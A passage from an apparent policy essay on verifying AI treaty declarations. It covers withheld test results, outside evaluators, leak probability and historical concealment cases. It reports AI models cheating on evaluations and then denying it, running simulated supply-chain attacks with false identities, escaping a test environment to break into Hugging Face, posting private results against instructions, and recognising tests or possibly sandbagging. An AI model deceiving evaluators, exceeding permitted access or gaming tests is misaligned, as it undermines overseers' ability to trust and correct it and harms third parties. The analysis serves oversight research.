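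| Treatment of cheating | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Implied 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% | Less than 16 hours |
| Discard | 3 ÷ 6 = 50% | 16 hours |
| Count as success | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% | More than 16 hours |

METR's actual estimates were much further apart.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
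| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The middle estimate is especially uncertain because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The highest estimate is far above the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

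Suppose a treaty required companies to declare "the model's 50% time horizon as measured by an independent evaluator", without specifying how to count cheating. OpenAI could report 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, and each answer would be literally true. If the treaty imposed extra restrictions on models with a horizon above 24 hours, a company would have a reason to choose 11.3. It could honestly defend that choice, because METR usually counts cheating as failure.

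That practice is sensible if the purpose is to find out whether a model can do long programming tasks, because a model that copies a hidden answer has not shown that it can write the program. But if inspectors are worried about cyber attacks, the cheating may be evidence of the ability they are looking for, since the model found and used a weakness in a computer system. The evaluators who read the transcripts could explain what the model did in each case, which would be more useful to inspectors than any of the three numbers.

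AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often did not admit this when testers asked them afterwards, so an evaluator who relied on a model's account of its work could unknowingly report a false result.

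Scores can also depend on the harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on the same test with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

### What outside testers see

Some people outside a company know more about its models than the public does. Some developers give AISI, a government body, special access to their models before or after release. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it can do as a trusted testing partner. OpenAI confirmed that the purpose was to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's underlying capability.

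The public product and a less restricted version can differ greatly. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests in OpenAI's test of writing proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a particular flaw. The version for approved security professionals completed 92%. An inspector who tested only the public product might conclude that Astra could hardly write exploits, but any tester with the other version would know this was wrong.

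AISI also tested how Astra behaved when it had a difficult hacking task and appeared to have internet access. The tests were run in a simulation, with other AI models simulating the outside systems. In some runs, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project that was not one of its targets and created false identities to deceive the project's developers. OpenAI reports that this behaviour occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether internet use was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

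*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gave higher figures from AISI's later report. With the cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two accounts may cover different sets of runs or count different actions. AISI's testers would know which, and could stop inspectors from treating the difference as evidence that OpenAI had hidden something.

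Outside testers are not fully independent witnesses. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information, and writes that it did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on nonpublic information. METR's earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried the same kind of notice. Inspectors could not rely on outside testers to speak freely unless a treaty released the testers from these agreements.

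METR's own measurement was so uncertain that it also relied on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, and on the general trend in AI progress, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. If a company withheld its highest score, an outside tester could unknowingly repeat the company's understatement of the model's capabilities. This is one reason proposals to place outside evaluators inside companies might help, if those evaluators could see results as staff produced them.

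### How internal tests stopped a release

Internal results can lead a company to change its plans, which gives more people a reason to learn about the results. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model sometimes went beyond what its instructions allowed.

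A treaty declaration might have missed this finding in two ways. If the treaty covered only released models, the company would not have had to declare GPT-6.1 Astra, even though a developer can keep using an unreleased model internally. If the treaty covered only capabilities, the company could have argued that the tests showed the model's tendencies, not its capabilities. But a model that gets around a restriction has also shown that it can, so evaluators' transcripts may contain evidence of both.

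Cancelling the release would also have given inspectors more people to question. The evaluators knew what the model had done, and whoever cancelled the release presumably needed an explanation. Product staff preparing for the October release would at least have known that the plan had changed. If the company had released the model anyway, fewer people might have had reason to hear about the results.

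### What evaluators could get wrong

An evaluator can only vouch for the model she tested. If a manager gave her a weaker checkpoint and told her it was the final one, she would honestly confirm a false declaration. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing the tested model with the one in use, which would address this, but an evaluator could not make the comparison herself without access to both sets of weights. Outside testers are in a weaker position. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, sending requests to the company's servers and receiving answers. API access does not in itself show a tester which model is answering.

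Evaluators may also miss some of a model's abilities. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound, because better prompts, more training or longer attempts might reveal more. Outside testers often have less time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. The security company Irregular found that Astra could solve 86 of its 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, but observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which have the strongest protections. OpenAI's own experts, as described above, saw the model break into the official version of a hardened browser. The two findings are compatible because the targets and conditions differed, but someone who had seen only Irregular's results could easily have underestimated Astra.

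Another difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo found that, at very high reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it had observed were not substantial evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere.

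More realistic tests make models less likely to recognize that they are being tested, but do not eliminate the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra continue them in a simulation. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these cases, compared with a rate of 0.76% in the original conversations, which were real work. Test software can also reveal more than its designers intend. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent in a closed test environment identified the institute by name and worked out the identity of one of its human operators.

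These rates are hard to interpret because they count only cases in which the model wrote about being tested, so they could be too low, and because a model may recognise a test without behaving differently. In simulated tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, OpenAI found that Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags for bad behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks. So awareness of the test did not seem to explain the improvement, at least where the models had written it down.

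Whether a model recognises a test also matters more for some results than for others. A model that behaves well only because it has noticed a test will mislead evaluators about its behaviour. A model that notices a programming test and still does its best will get an accurate score, but if it deliberately does worse, evaluators may be unable to tell whether the low score reflects a lack of ability or of effort. A high score is much less open to this doubt, provided the model did not cheat or remember the answers. Inspectors could therefore place more weight on an evaluator who said she had seen Heron score 61 than on one who said it had never scored above 22.

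## How few people could know a withheld result?

An evaluator who saw Heron score 61 would be an excellent witness, but only if inspectors found her or she came to them. That depends partly on how many other people know the score. Baker and colleagues argue for whistleblowers and interviews on the grounds that a large group would find it hard to collude without anyone talking. Hundreds of people help build a large model, but a company might need only a few accomplices to withhold one test result.

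### How many people build a model, and how many see a score

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that three developers named in their papers on models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The figures are hard to compare because each company decided for itself whom to call a contributor. The GPT-4 figures exclude staff at Microsoft, which helped with the infrastructure. All three lists probably omit product staff, suppliers' employees, and the people who build and maintain data centers.

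Most of these people would never need to see a particular test result. A person could know about Heron's result of 61 only by running the test, reading its output, or hearing about it from someone who had.

According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the team and says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Under a similar structure, Heron's score might go from two evaluators to the cybersecurity lead, then to the head of safety, and then to two executives who approve the declaration. With one engineer who maintains the test software, that makes seven people, or about one for every 41 names on GPT-4's list.

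Not all seven would know that the company had withheld the result, because the evaluators might assume that the executives had declared it. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially view some of their employer's claims, which would help those who know a score notice that it had been withheld.

### How companies restrict information

AI companies already compartmentalize information, mainly to protect their technology from rivals and spies. The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a Financial Times account of "information tenting" at OpenAI, which lets employees access only projects they are cleared for. The company used it for o1, its first reasoning model. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only staff cleared for o1 could discuss it in shared offices, and quotes a person familiar with the policies as saying, "You either had everything or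 nothing." OpenAI has since refined the approach.

Although an all-or-nothing rule works well for hiding a project from the rest of the company, it does little to hide one result from the people on the project. If everyone cleared for Heron could open the folder of test reports, dozens of people might see the 61. To prevent that, the company would need to limit access to a smaller group within the project, and some of the people it excluded might wonder why they had lost access.

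A company can also restrict some projects more tightly than others. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. According to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. Both accounts could be true, because a company can be careless with most of its work and still protect a few projects. It would presumably keep a withheld result with the protected ones.

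AI tools that search internal documents make careless storage riskier. The Reuters report describes an OpenAI engineer whom US authorities charged in October 2026 with planting a recording device in a conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an employee AI tool to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Employees once had to know roughly where a document was, but with a tool like this, someone who asked an innocent question about Heron could receive the June test report if its owner forgot to restrict it.

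Companies have also tightened security around their strongest models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused many research workloads and says it examined each one before deciding whether it could resume. It has also introduced stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints for Astra and similar models.

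These measures are meant to prevent theft and escapes, but they could also help a company hide a capability, since fewer employees could load a checkpoint and try it themselves. But the security staff who examine a workload have to learn something about it. To test Heron secretly, a company would have to deceive these reviewers, tell them about the test, or exempt it from review, and an exemption might attract attention.

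### A score, a checkpoint and a whole run

The number of people who must know also depends on what the company hides. The ranges below are illustrative guesses for a large developer, based on the jobs each deception would require.

| What the company hides | People who would have to know about it | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| One score | Evaluators who ran the test, their managers, executives who approve the declaration | 3 to 15 |
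| A stronger checkpoint | Post-training staff who made it, infrastructure staff who store and run it, evaluators, some users, senior managers | 15 to 100 |
| A whole training run | Pretraining, data, post-training and cluster staff, finance staff, senior managers | 50 to several hundred |

A single score is the easiest to hide. If the cybersecurity lead ran the June test herself and told only the head of safety and one executive, three people would know. If she presented the result at a meeting, close to 15 would know. The engineers who built the better test tools might not know the score, but they could tell inspectors that a test had probably taken place.

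Suppose instead that the company declares Heron's final checkpoint from May, continues training in secret, and keeps a much stronger version from July. Somebody has to train, store and run the July version. A developer can keep a model's identity from the public while many of its staff know about it. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not publicly named, played a key role in the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. The staff who trained, tested and deactivated that model presumably knew which one it was.

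Hiding a whole run involves the most people, and GPT-4's 85 core contributors give a rough idea of how many. The company could keep most of them unaware of the deception by telling them the run was part of a declared project, but dozens of people would then have no reason to lie about it. If an inspector asked a cluster engineer what had run in July, the engineer might describe the hidden run in detail, believing the inspector already knew about it.

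Smaller projects need fewer people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers could have discovered around half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips or their equivalent. One or two researchers could run experiments of that size. If a treaty required companies to declare the results of such experiments, a withheld result might have hardly any witnesses.

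### Why a useful result is hard to confine

A company would usually withhold a result to avoid restrictions on a model it wanted to use. To profit from the model, the company would have to let people use it, and those people would find out some of what it could do.

Internal deployment is the main example. Employees at OpenAI can give internally deployed models access to Slack, the company's code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's own account. If 200 researchers gave Heron this kind of access and used it every day, many would notice that it was much better at writing research code than the previous model. They might not learn about the 61, which measured Heron's ability to break into computer systems. Internal use reveals the abilities that employees have a reason to use, so a company could more easily hide a dangerous skill unrelated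 to their work.

The company could let only ten researchers use Heron, but it would lose most of the benefit. It might also want to act on the test result, for example by giving the cybersecurity team more chips or planning a product for government customers. Whoever approved the chips or the product would expect a reason. The managers could invent one, but they would have to keep it consistent with what other staff could see.

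Staff turnover also increases the number of people who have known a withheld result. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. Other staff leave, and the Financial Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) shows that some of them later talk to reporters. If ten jobs require knowledge of a result and a new person takes over each job after two and a half years, 20 people will have known the result after five years, and ten of them will have moved to other work or left the company.

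Facts that engineers need for their daily work can spread even further. Before OpenAI released Astra, the press had reported on the method behind part of its internal architecture (Kahn, 2026). A test score is easier to keep secret because few people need it to do their jobs.

### The leak formula

A simple formula shows how the number of people affects the chance of a leak. Suppose that n people know a secret, and that each has the same chance p of revealing it in any given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them reveals it within t years is:

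P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n·t)

The chance that one person keeps the secret for one year is 1 − p, so the chance that all n people keep it for t years is (1 − p)^(nt). The chance of at least one leak, deliberate or accidental, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^(nt).

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to ask whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. His version is:

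L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^n])

For small groups, the two formulas give almost the same answer. For very large groups, Grimes' formula gives a lower chance of a leak, because the part in square brackets can never exceed 1. This limits the expected number of leaks to one a year, however many people know the secret.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and calculated the lowest p that would make this true.

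| Secret | People involved, as assumed | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.000409% |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.000420% |
| Unreliable forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

The lowest estimate is about 4 in a million. If all 287 people on GPT-4's list knew a secret for five years, the simple formula would give:

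1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^(287 × 5) ≈ 0.006

That is a 0.6% chance of a leak. An assumed p of 1% gives a completely different answer.

| Chance of a leak within five years | p = 0.000409% (Grimes' lowest) | p = 0.0245% (Grimes' highest) | p = 1% (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 0.02% | 1.2% | 39% |
| 30 people | 0.06% | 3.6% | 78% |
| 287 people | 0.6% | 30% | Over 99.99% |

Staff turnover raises the chance of a leak further. In the example with ten jobs and one change of staff, the first ten people know the result for five years and their replacements know it for two and a half. That makes 75 person-years instead of 50, and with a p of 1% the chance rises from 39% to 53%.

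### Why nobody knows the right value of p

The formula is most useful for comparing groups of different sizes. A negotiator cannot use it to determine whether a withheld result would probably leak, because the answer depends so heavily on p.

Grimes deliberately chose figures that made secrets look easy to keep. For PRISM he counted the NSA's whole staff, although he thought far fewer employees probably knew about the programme. If only 300 had known, the same method would give a p of about 0.04%, or 100 times his estimate. The chance of a leak among 287 people over five years would then be 44% instead of 0.6%.

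His choice of cases could bias the estimate in the other direction, because all three secrets eventually came out. If 100 secrets are each known to 100 people for five years, and ten leak at the end, that makes ten leaks in 50,000 person-years, a true rate of 0.02% per person per year. A researcher who could study only the ten exposed secrets would count ten leaks in 5,000 person-years and estimate 0.2%, which is ten times too high. Grimes acknowledges this problem but argues that his other assumptions were cautious enough to outweigh it. Nobody can fully check this, because researchers can't count the secrets that never came out.

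Two episodes at OpenAI show how much the rate can vary within one company. In April 2023, executives told the whole staff that a hacker had stolen details of the company's technology from an internal forum. The public did not find out until July 2024 (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). If the company had 400 employees, the secret lasted about 500 person-years, which suggests a p of roughly 0.2%. That is a fifth of the assumed 1%, but almost 500 times Grimes' lowest estimate.

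The second secret lasted about a day. On a Wednesday in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the US government had asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. By Thursday, the press had reported the plan, including Axios in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). For a staff of several thousand, disclosure that fast would imply a p of several percent or more.

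Both episodes also became public, so they have the same bias as Grimes' cases. They differ from a withheld result because executives had told everyone, and employees who kept quiet were not helping to break a treaty. Someone who knew about Heron's 61 might feel a stronger duty to speak, but would be easier to identify as one of seven possible sources.

Grimes expects p to depend on how committed people are to the secret, which is one reason it might differ between a company and a state programme. Company employees can resign, find similar work elsewhere and talk to journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) had more than two dozen sources. A state can vet people before they join, monitor them afterwards and imprison those who talk, and some weapons programmes have kept much larger groups quiet for years. Baker and colleagues regard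 small, well-vetted and closely watched groups as a weak point of any system that relies on staff. If a government helped a company break a treaty, the company's employees might soon work under similar conditions.

The formula also assumes that people act independently, but colleagues often share loyalties, fears and managers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone at a company is too frightened to talk, so that p is zero, and a 50% chance that p is 2%. The average p is still 1%, but the chance of a leak among 287 people over five years falls from over 99.99% to about 50%. Once a group is large, adding people barely raises the chance of a leak if they would all stay silent for the same reason. Ten people spread across two companies might therefore be more useful to inspectors than 20 in one, for example if an outside tester had seen the same result.

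People can also influence one another in the opposite direction. An evaluator who hears a colleague object to a false declaration may become more willing to object herself. In a later account of his model, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes describes the process as memoryless, meaning that the risk in any year does not depend on earlier events. In real groups, however, a dismissal, a scandal or a new treaty could suddenly change how many people are willing to speak.

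Finally, these estimates describe leaks that happen without inspectors asking questions. Someone who would never contact a journalist might still answer honestly in an interview, so p could be a poor guide to what inspectors would learn.

### If AI agents run the tests

Automation could reduce the number of human witnesses more than compartmentalization does. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, with about 30,000 agents running at a time on its main platform. People still supervised the work, and the estimate is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to produce it. The figure doesn't measure the share of safety tests run by agents, but agents can already do much of an evaluator's work, including setting up the test software, reading transcripts and summarising the results.

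Suppose agents ran Heron's June test and sent a summary to the head of safety, who told one executive. Two people would know the score instead of seven. With a p of 1%, the chance of a leak within five years would fall from 30% to about 10%. Both would be senior managers, who may have more to lose from a leak than a junior evaluator, so their p might be lower.

They would know less about the result, too, because they would have read or heard only a summary. In an extreme case, the agents could store the 61 in a database that no employee opened, and everyone at the company could truthfully say they had never heard of it. A treaty could prevent this by requiring companies to declare results recorded by software, whether or not a person had read them.

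Baker and colleagues argue that even if AI could do all the engineering, companies would still have leaders, data centers would still need staff to build and maintain them, and people might still oversee how the company used its models. These people would be better witnesses to a hidden run than to a hidden score. A data-center technician, for example, could notice unexplained work on the chips but would have no reason to see a test report. But if a company instructed its agents to leave high scores out of their summaries, somebody would probably have written or approved that instruction, and that person would know about the deception even without knowing the scores.

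AI agents might also reveal secrets themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A company could remove or omit this training, but whoever chose to do so would become another human witness. Even without such training, current models do not reliably keep secrets. One of OpenAI's unreleased models ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them publicly, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

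Scher expects automation to both help and hinder verification. Companies can copy AI systems easily, and inspectors would find them harder to detect than human researchers. But intensive monitoring raises fewer legal and ethical objections when applied to AI systems than to people. A treaty could allow inspectors to read everything an agent wrote while it tested Heron, which few employees would accept for their own messages. Inspectors would still need a way to check that the company had not altered or deleted those records before the inspection.

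## What happened when earlier programmes hid results from inspectors?

No inspector has yet questioned AI staff under a treaty, so the best evidence of how such witnesses would behave comes from earlier deceptions. The Soviet Union and Iraq both ran secret biological weapons programmes, and Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software designed to cheat emissions tests. All three deceptions were eventually exposed, as were the cases Grimes studied, so they may make concealment look harder than it is.

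### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop or produce biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 while greatly expanding its own programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision to expand around 1969, when the United States ended its programme. The Soviet programme became by far the largest and most sophisticated of any country, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

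The Ministry of Defence ran five of the sites itself. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 more institutes and factories worked under civilian cover. Some were within the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture, and others belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

Some of the programme's own staff believed the cover story, at least for a time. In 1974, the defence ministry offered the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik a laboratory with an unlimited budget and told him to recruit 400 of the best scientists. The stated aim was to help Soviet microbiology compete with the West. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he realised only after the laboratory was running that he had joined a weapons programme. The laboratory designed equipment and production methods for weapons, though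 officially its staff developed vaccines and ways to protect crops. If its director could start work without knowing this, some of his recruits may have believed the official version for longer.

The convention created no inspectors, and foreign governments had little to measure. Their best clue was a 1979 anthrax epidemic in a Sverdlovsk neighbourhood just downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed natural causes, such as tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not know how large the programme was.

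Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989. By then he directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, according to a book presentation at the University of Maryland (2013). He described work on genetically engineered pathogens and a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Governments kept his evidence quiet. The British press did not name him until January 1993, when he gave his first interview to The Spectator (1993) and the BBC.

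His defection did not make the Soviet government confess. The journalist David Hoffman published internal memos on how officials reacted in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). In December 1989, officials decided to keep blaming natural causes for the epidemic. The following month, the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft that proposed sharing some information with the United States. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet denial, and a deputy foreign minister backed down the next day. Two Communist Party staff members complained that the deputy minister had no right to disclose information about biological weapons even in the draft.

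Britain and the United States protested formally on May 14, 1990. The next day, the Politburo member who oversaw military industry sent the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev a highly selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to the world and to one another, including their president. A leader who relied on such an account could sign a false declaration without knowing how much it left out, as could an AI company's chief executive who had read only a summary of the test results.

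British and American experts visited Soviet sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious, but the denials continued. In 1992 another senior scientist, Ken Alibek, defected and gave further details, so Western governments could compare two insiders' accounts. The memos showed that officials knew there was something to hide and argued about how to hide it, but the public could not read them until about 20 years later.

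### What inspectors found in Iraq before anyone defected

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the declarations. Iraq had to submit what the Security Council called a "full, final and complete disclosure" for each type of weapon.

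For four years, Iraq claimed that its biological work had been a small defensive research project. It said that ten people had worked on the project until autumn 1990 and had produced ten papers. The staff figure had some basis in fact, since Iraq later said that ten people had been working on biological weapons at the end of 1985, before the programme grew. Heron's declared score of 22 would mislead inspectors in the same way, because it was a real result from an early stage.

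UNSCOM made its most important discovery by comparing Iraq's purchases with its needs. Growth media are nutrients for growing bacteria. Hospitals use them to diagnose infections, but a weapons factory can use them to grow anthrax. In a report from April 1995, four months before the defection, the United Nations (1995) gave the figures:

| Growth media | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Imported by one Iraqi agency in 1988 | Nearly 39,000 kg |
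| Used by all Iraqi hospitals in a year | Less than 200 kg |
| Found by UNSCOM in storage | About 22,000 kg |
| Missing | About 17,000 kg |

At 200 kg a year, the imported growth media would have lasted Iraqi hospitals about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. Hospitals normally receive media in packages of up to 1 kg because an opened package spoils quickly, but Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kg.

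Iraq called the purchase a mistake. It said that it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to hospitals, where rioters had destroyed all of it and the records after the war. None of the growth media had gone to regions without riots. Iraq produced documents to support part of this story, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

Inspectors had similar doubts about a factory called Al Hakam. Iraq said the factory made animal feed, but its designers had included costly air filters suited to work with infectious material. No foreign contractor had visited the site. When UNSCOM asked for the ventilation plan of one building, Iraq replied that it had lost that page.

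Suppliers also helped the inspectors. One confirmed that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains suited to weapons, which Iraq denied. UNSCOM had asked several governments about sales to Iraq. Israel provided papers documenting a British company's sale of ten tons of growth media, according to a New York Times report relayed by the news agency JTA.

Interviews with Iraqis also contributed, although nobody had confessed. The UK's Iraq Inquiry quotes UNSCOM as saying that inspections and interviews had led it to a firm assessment that Iraq's biological declarations were fundamentally wrong. But in its April 1995 report, UNSCOM could say only that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of the media to make biological agents. Inspectors could not tell from the missing 17 tonnes how much agent Iraq had made or whether it had put any into weapons.

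On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme and had made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but it still denied filling any weapons. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the admission to UNSCOM's own investigations. Iraq also had a political motive, because it wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions and had said it would discuss biology if the prospects for that looked good. The defection played no part in the admission, which Aita (1995) reported in *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions* on July 11, almost four weeks before the defector left Baghdad.

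### What changed after Hussein Kamel left

General Hussein Kamel had run Iraq's banned weapons programmes for long periods. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), which contains UNSCOM's October report, and the record of Kamel's interview show the order of events.

| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 4 | Iraq submits a formal biological declaration that still denies filling weapons |
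| August 7 | Kamel leaves Baghdad for Jordan |
| August 17 | Iraq withdraws the declaration and admits filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads |
| August 20 | UNSCOM collects documents from a farm |
| August 22 | UNSCOM and nuclear inspectors interview Kamel |

Iraq made its most important admission about its biological weapons programme five days before Kamel spoke to UNSCOM, probably because it expected him to reveal the secret anyway. Both sides had an obvious reason to shift the blame. Iraqi officials blamed Kamel for the deception and said he had ordered technical staff to hide information without telling senior ministers. Kamel told the inspectors that the decision to disclose everything had been his.

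Kamel added less to the biological investigation than his rank might suggest. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), he often just confirmed what inspectors put to him. When he said Iraq had made very few biological warheads, UNSCOM's chairman suggested 25, and Kamel agreed. His agreement was weak independent evidence because Iraq had already given UNSCOM the same number. Kamel also said he did not remember medical terms. He placed most of the anthrax work at a facility in Dora, whereas Iraq declared that it had made botulinum toxin there. He might have misremembered, or Iraq's new account might have been wrong.

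He gave inspectors more useful information about how Iraq hid things. He said that the state weapons organisation had asked staff to take documents home, and that a special guard unit was hiding missile launchers and computer disks in the same place.

An Iraqi general directed the inspectors to the farm, which he said belonged to Kamel. Boxes in a locked chicken house there held more than half a million pages of documents. Most of the pages concerned nuclear work, but many dealt with biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Iraq had claimed that it destroyed all such records in 1991. It now admitted that a "high authority" had ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack up their important documents and hand them to security officers, without written orders or receipts.

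UNSCOM used the new information to correct Iraq's earlier declarations. Iraq had said, for example, that it destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, but it had destroyed 83. It had inflated the figure to hide its production of missile engines. An AI company could similarly declare that it had deleted a strong checkpoint that its researchers were still using.

UNSCOM considered the farm documents one of its biggest breakthroughs in four years, but it thought the biological papers were only a fraction of those the programme had produced, and it did not believe Iraq's new account was complete. In December, the United Nations (1995) reported that inspectors would have needed considerably more time to resolve their questions without Iraq's admissions. A later report by the United Nations (1999) divided UNSCOM's disarmament work into the periods before and after Kamel's departure. That division fits the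 investigation as a whole, but inspectors had already disproved Iraq's main lie about its biological programme before he left.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's deception is the closest of the three to a withheld AI test result, because the company hid how its product performed. The main source is the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of 2017, in which Volkswagen accepted a detailed statement of facts. BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal* notes that the statement draws heavily on an inquiry by a law firm Volkswagen hired. The statement is strong evidence against the company because Volkswagen agreed to it, but it is weaker evidence about individual employees, who did not agree to it.

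In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel engine for the United States. Their supervisors realised that the company could not meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides and still make a car that enough people would buy. The engineers instead wrote software that recognised the official test, in which regulators run cars on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected this pattern, it turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit.

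The engineers knew that the software was for beating the test. In May 2006, one of them warned colleagues by email that an "acoustic function" borrowed from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, was purely a way to do this and that they absolutely could not use it in the American cars. That autumn, junior engineers took their objections to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. He told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. The engineer James Liang admitted in his plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that he had helped plan the software.

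More people learned the secret in 2012, after parts began to fail in some customers' cars and engineers suspected that the software was keeping the cars in test mode on the road. They showed two supervisors a document explaining this, and each supervisor told them to destroy it. The engineers then improved the software by having it check whether the driver was turning the steering wheel, which does not happen during tests on rollers. The company told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

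Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the gap by measuring the emissions of three diesel vehicles on the road, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation. Two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount. Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014.

Regulators could not tell from the road tests why the emissions were so high. For more than a year, Volkswagen's representatives blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs that did not address the real cause. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, ran more tests and asked increasingly detailed questions. Regulators then threatened not to approve the next year's cars.

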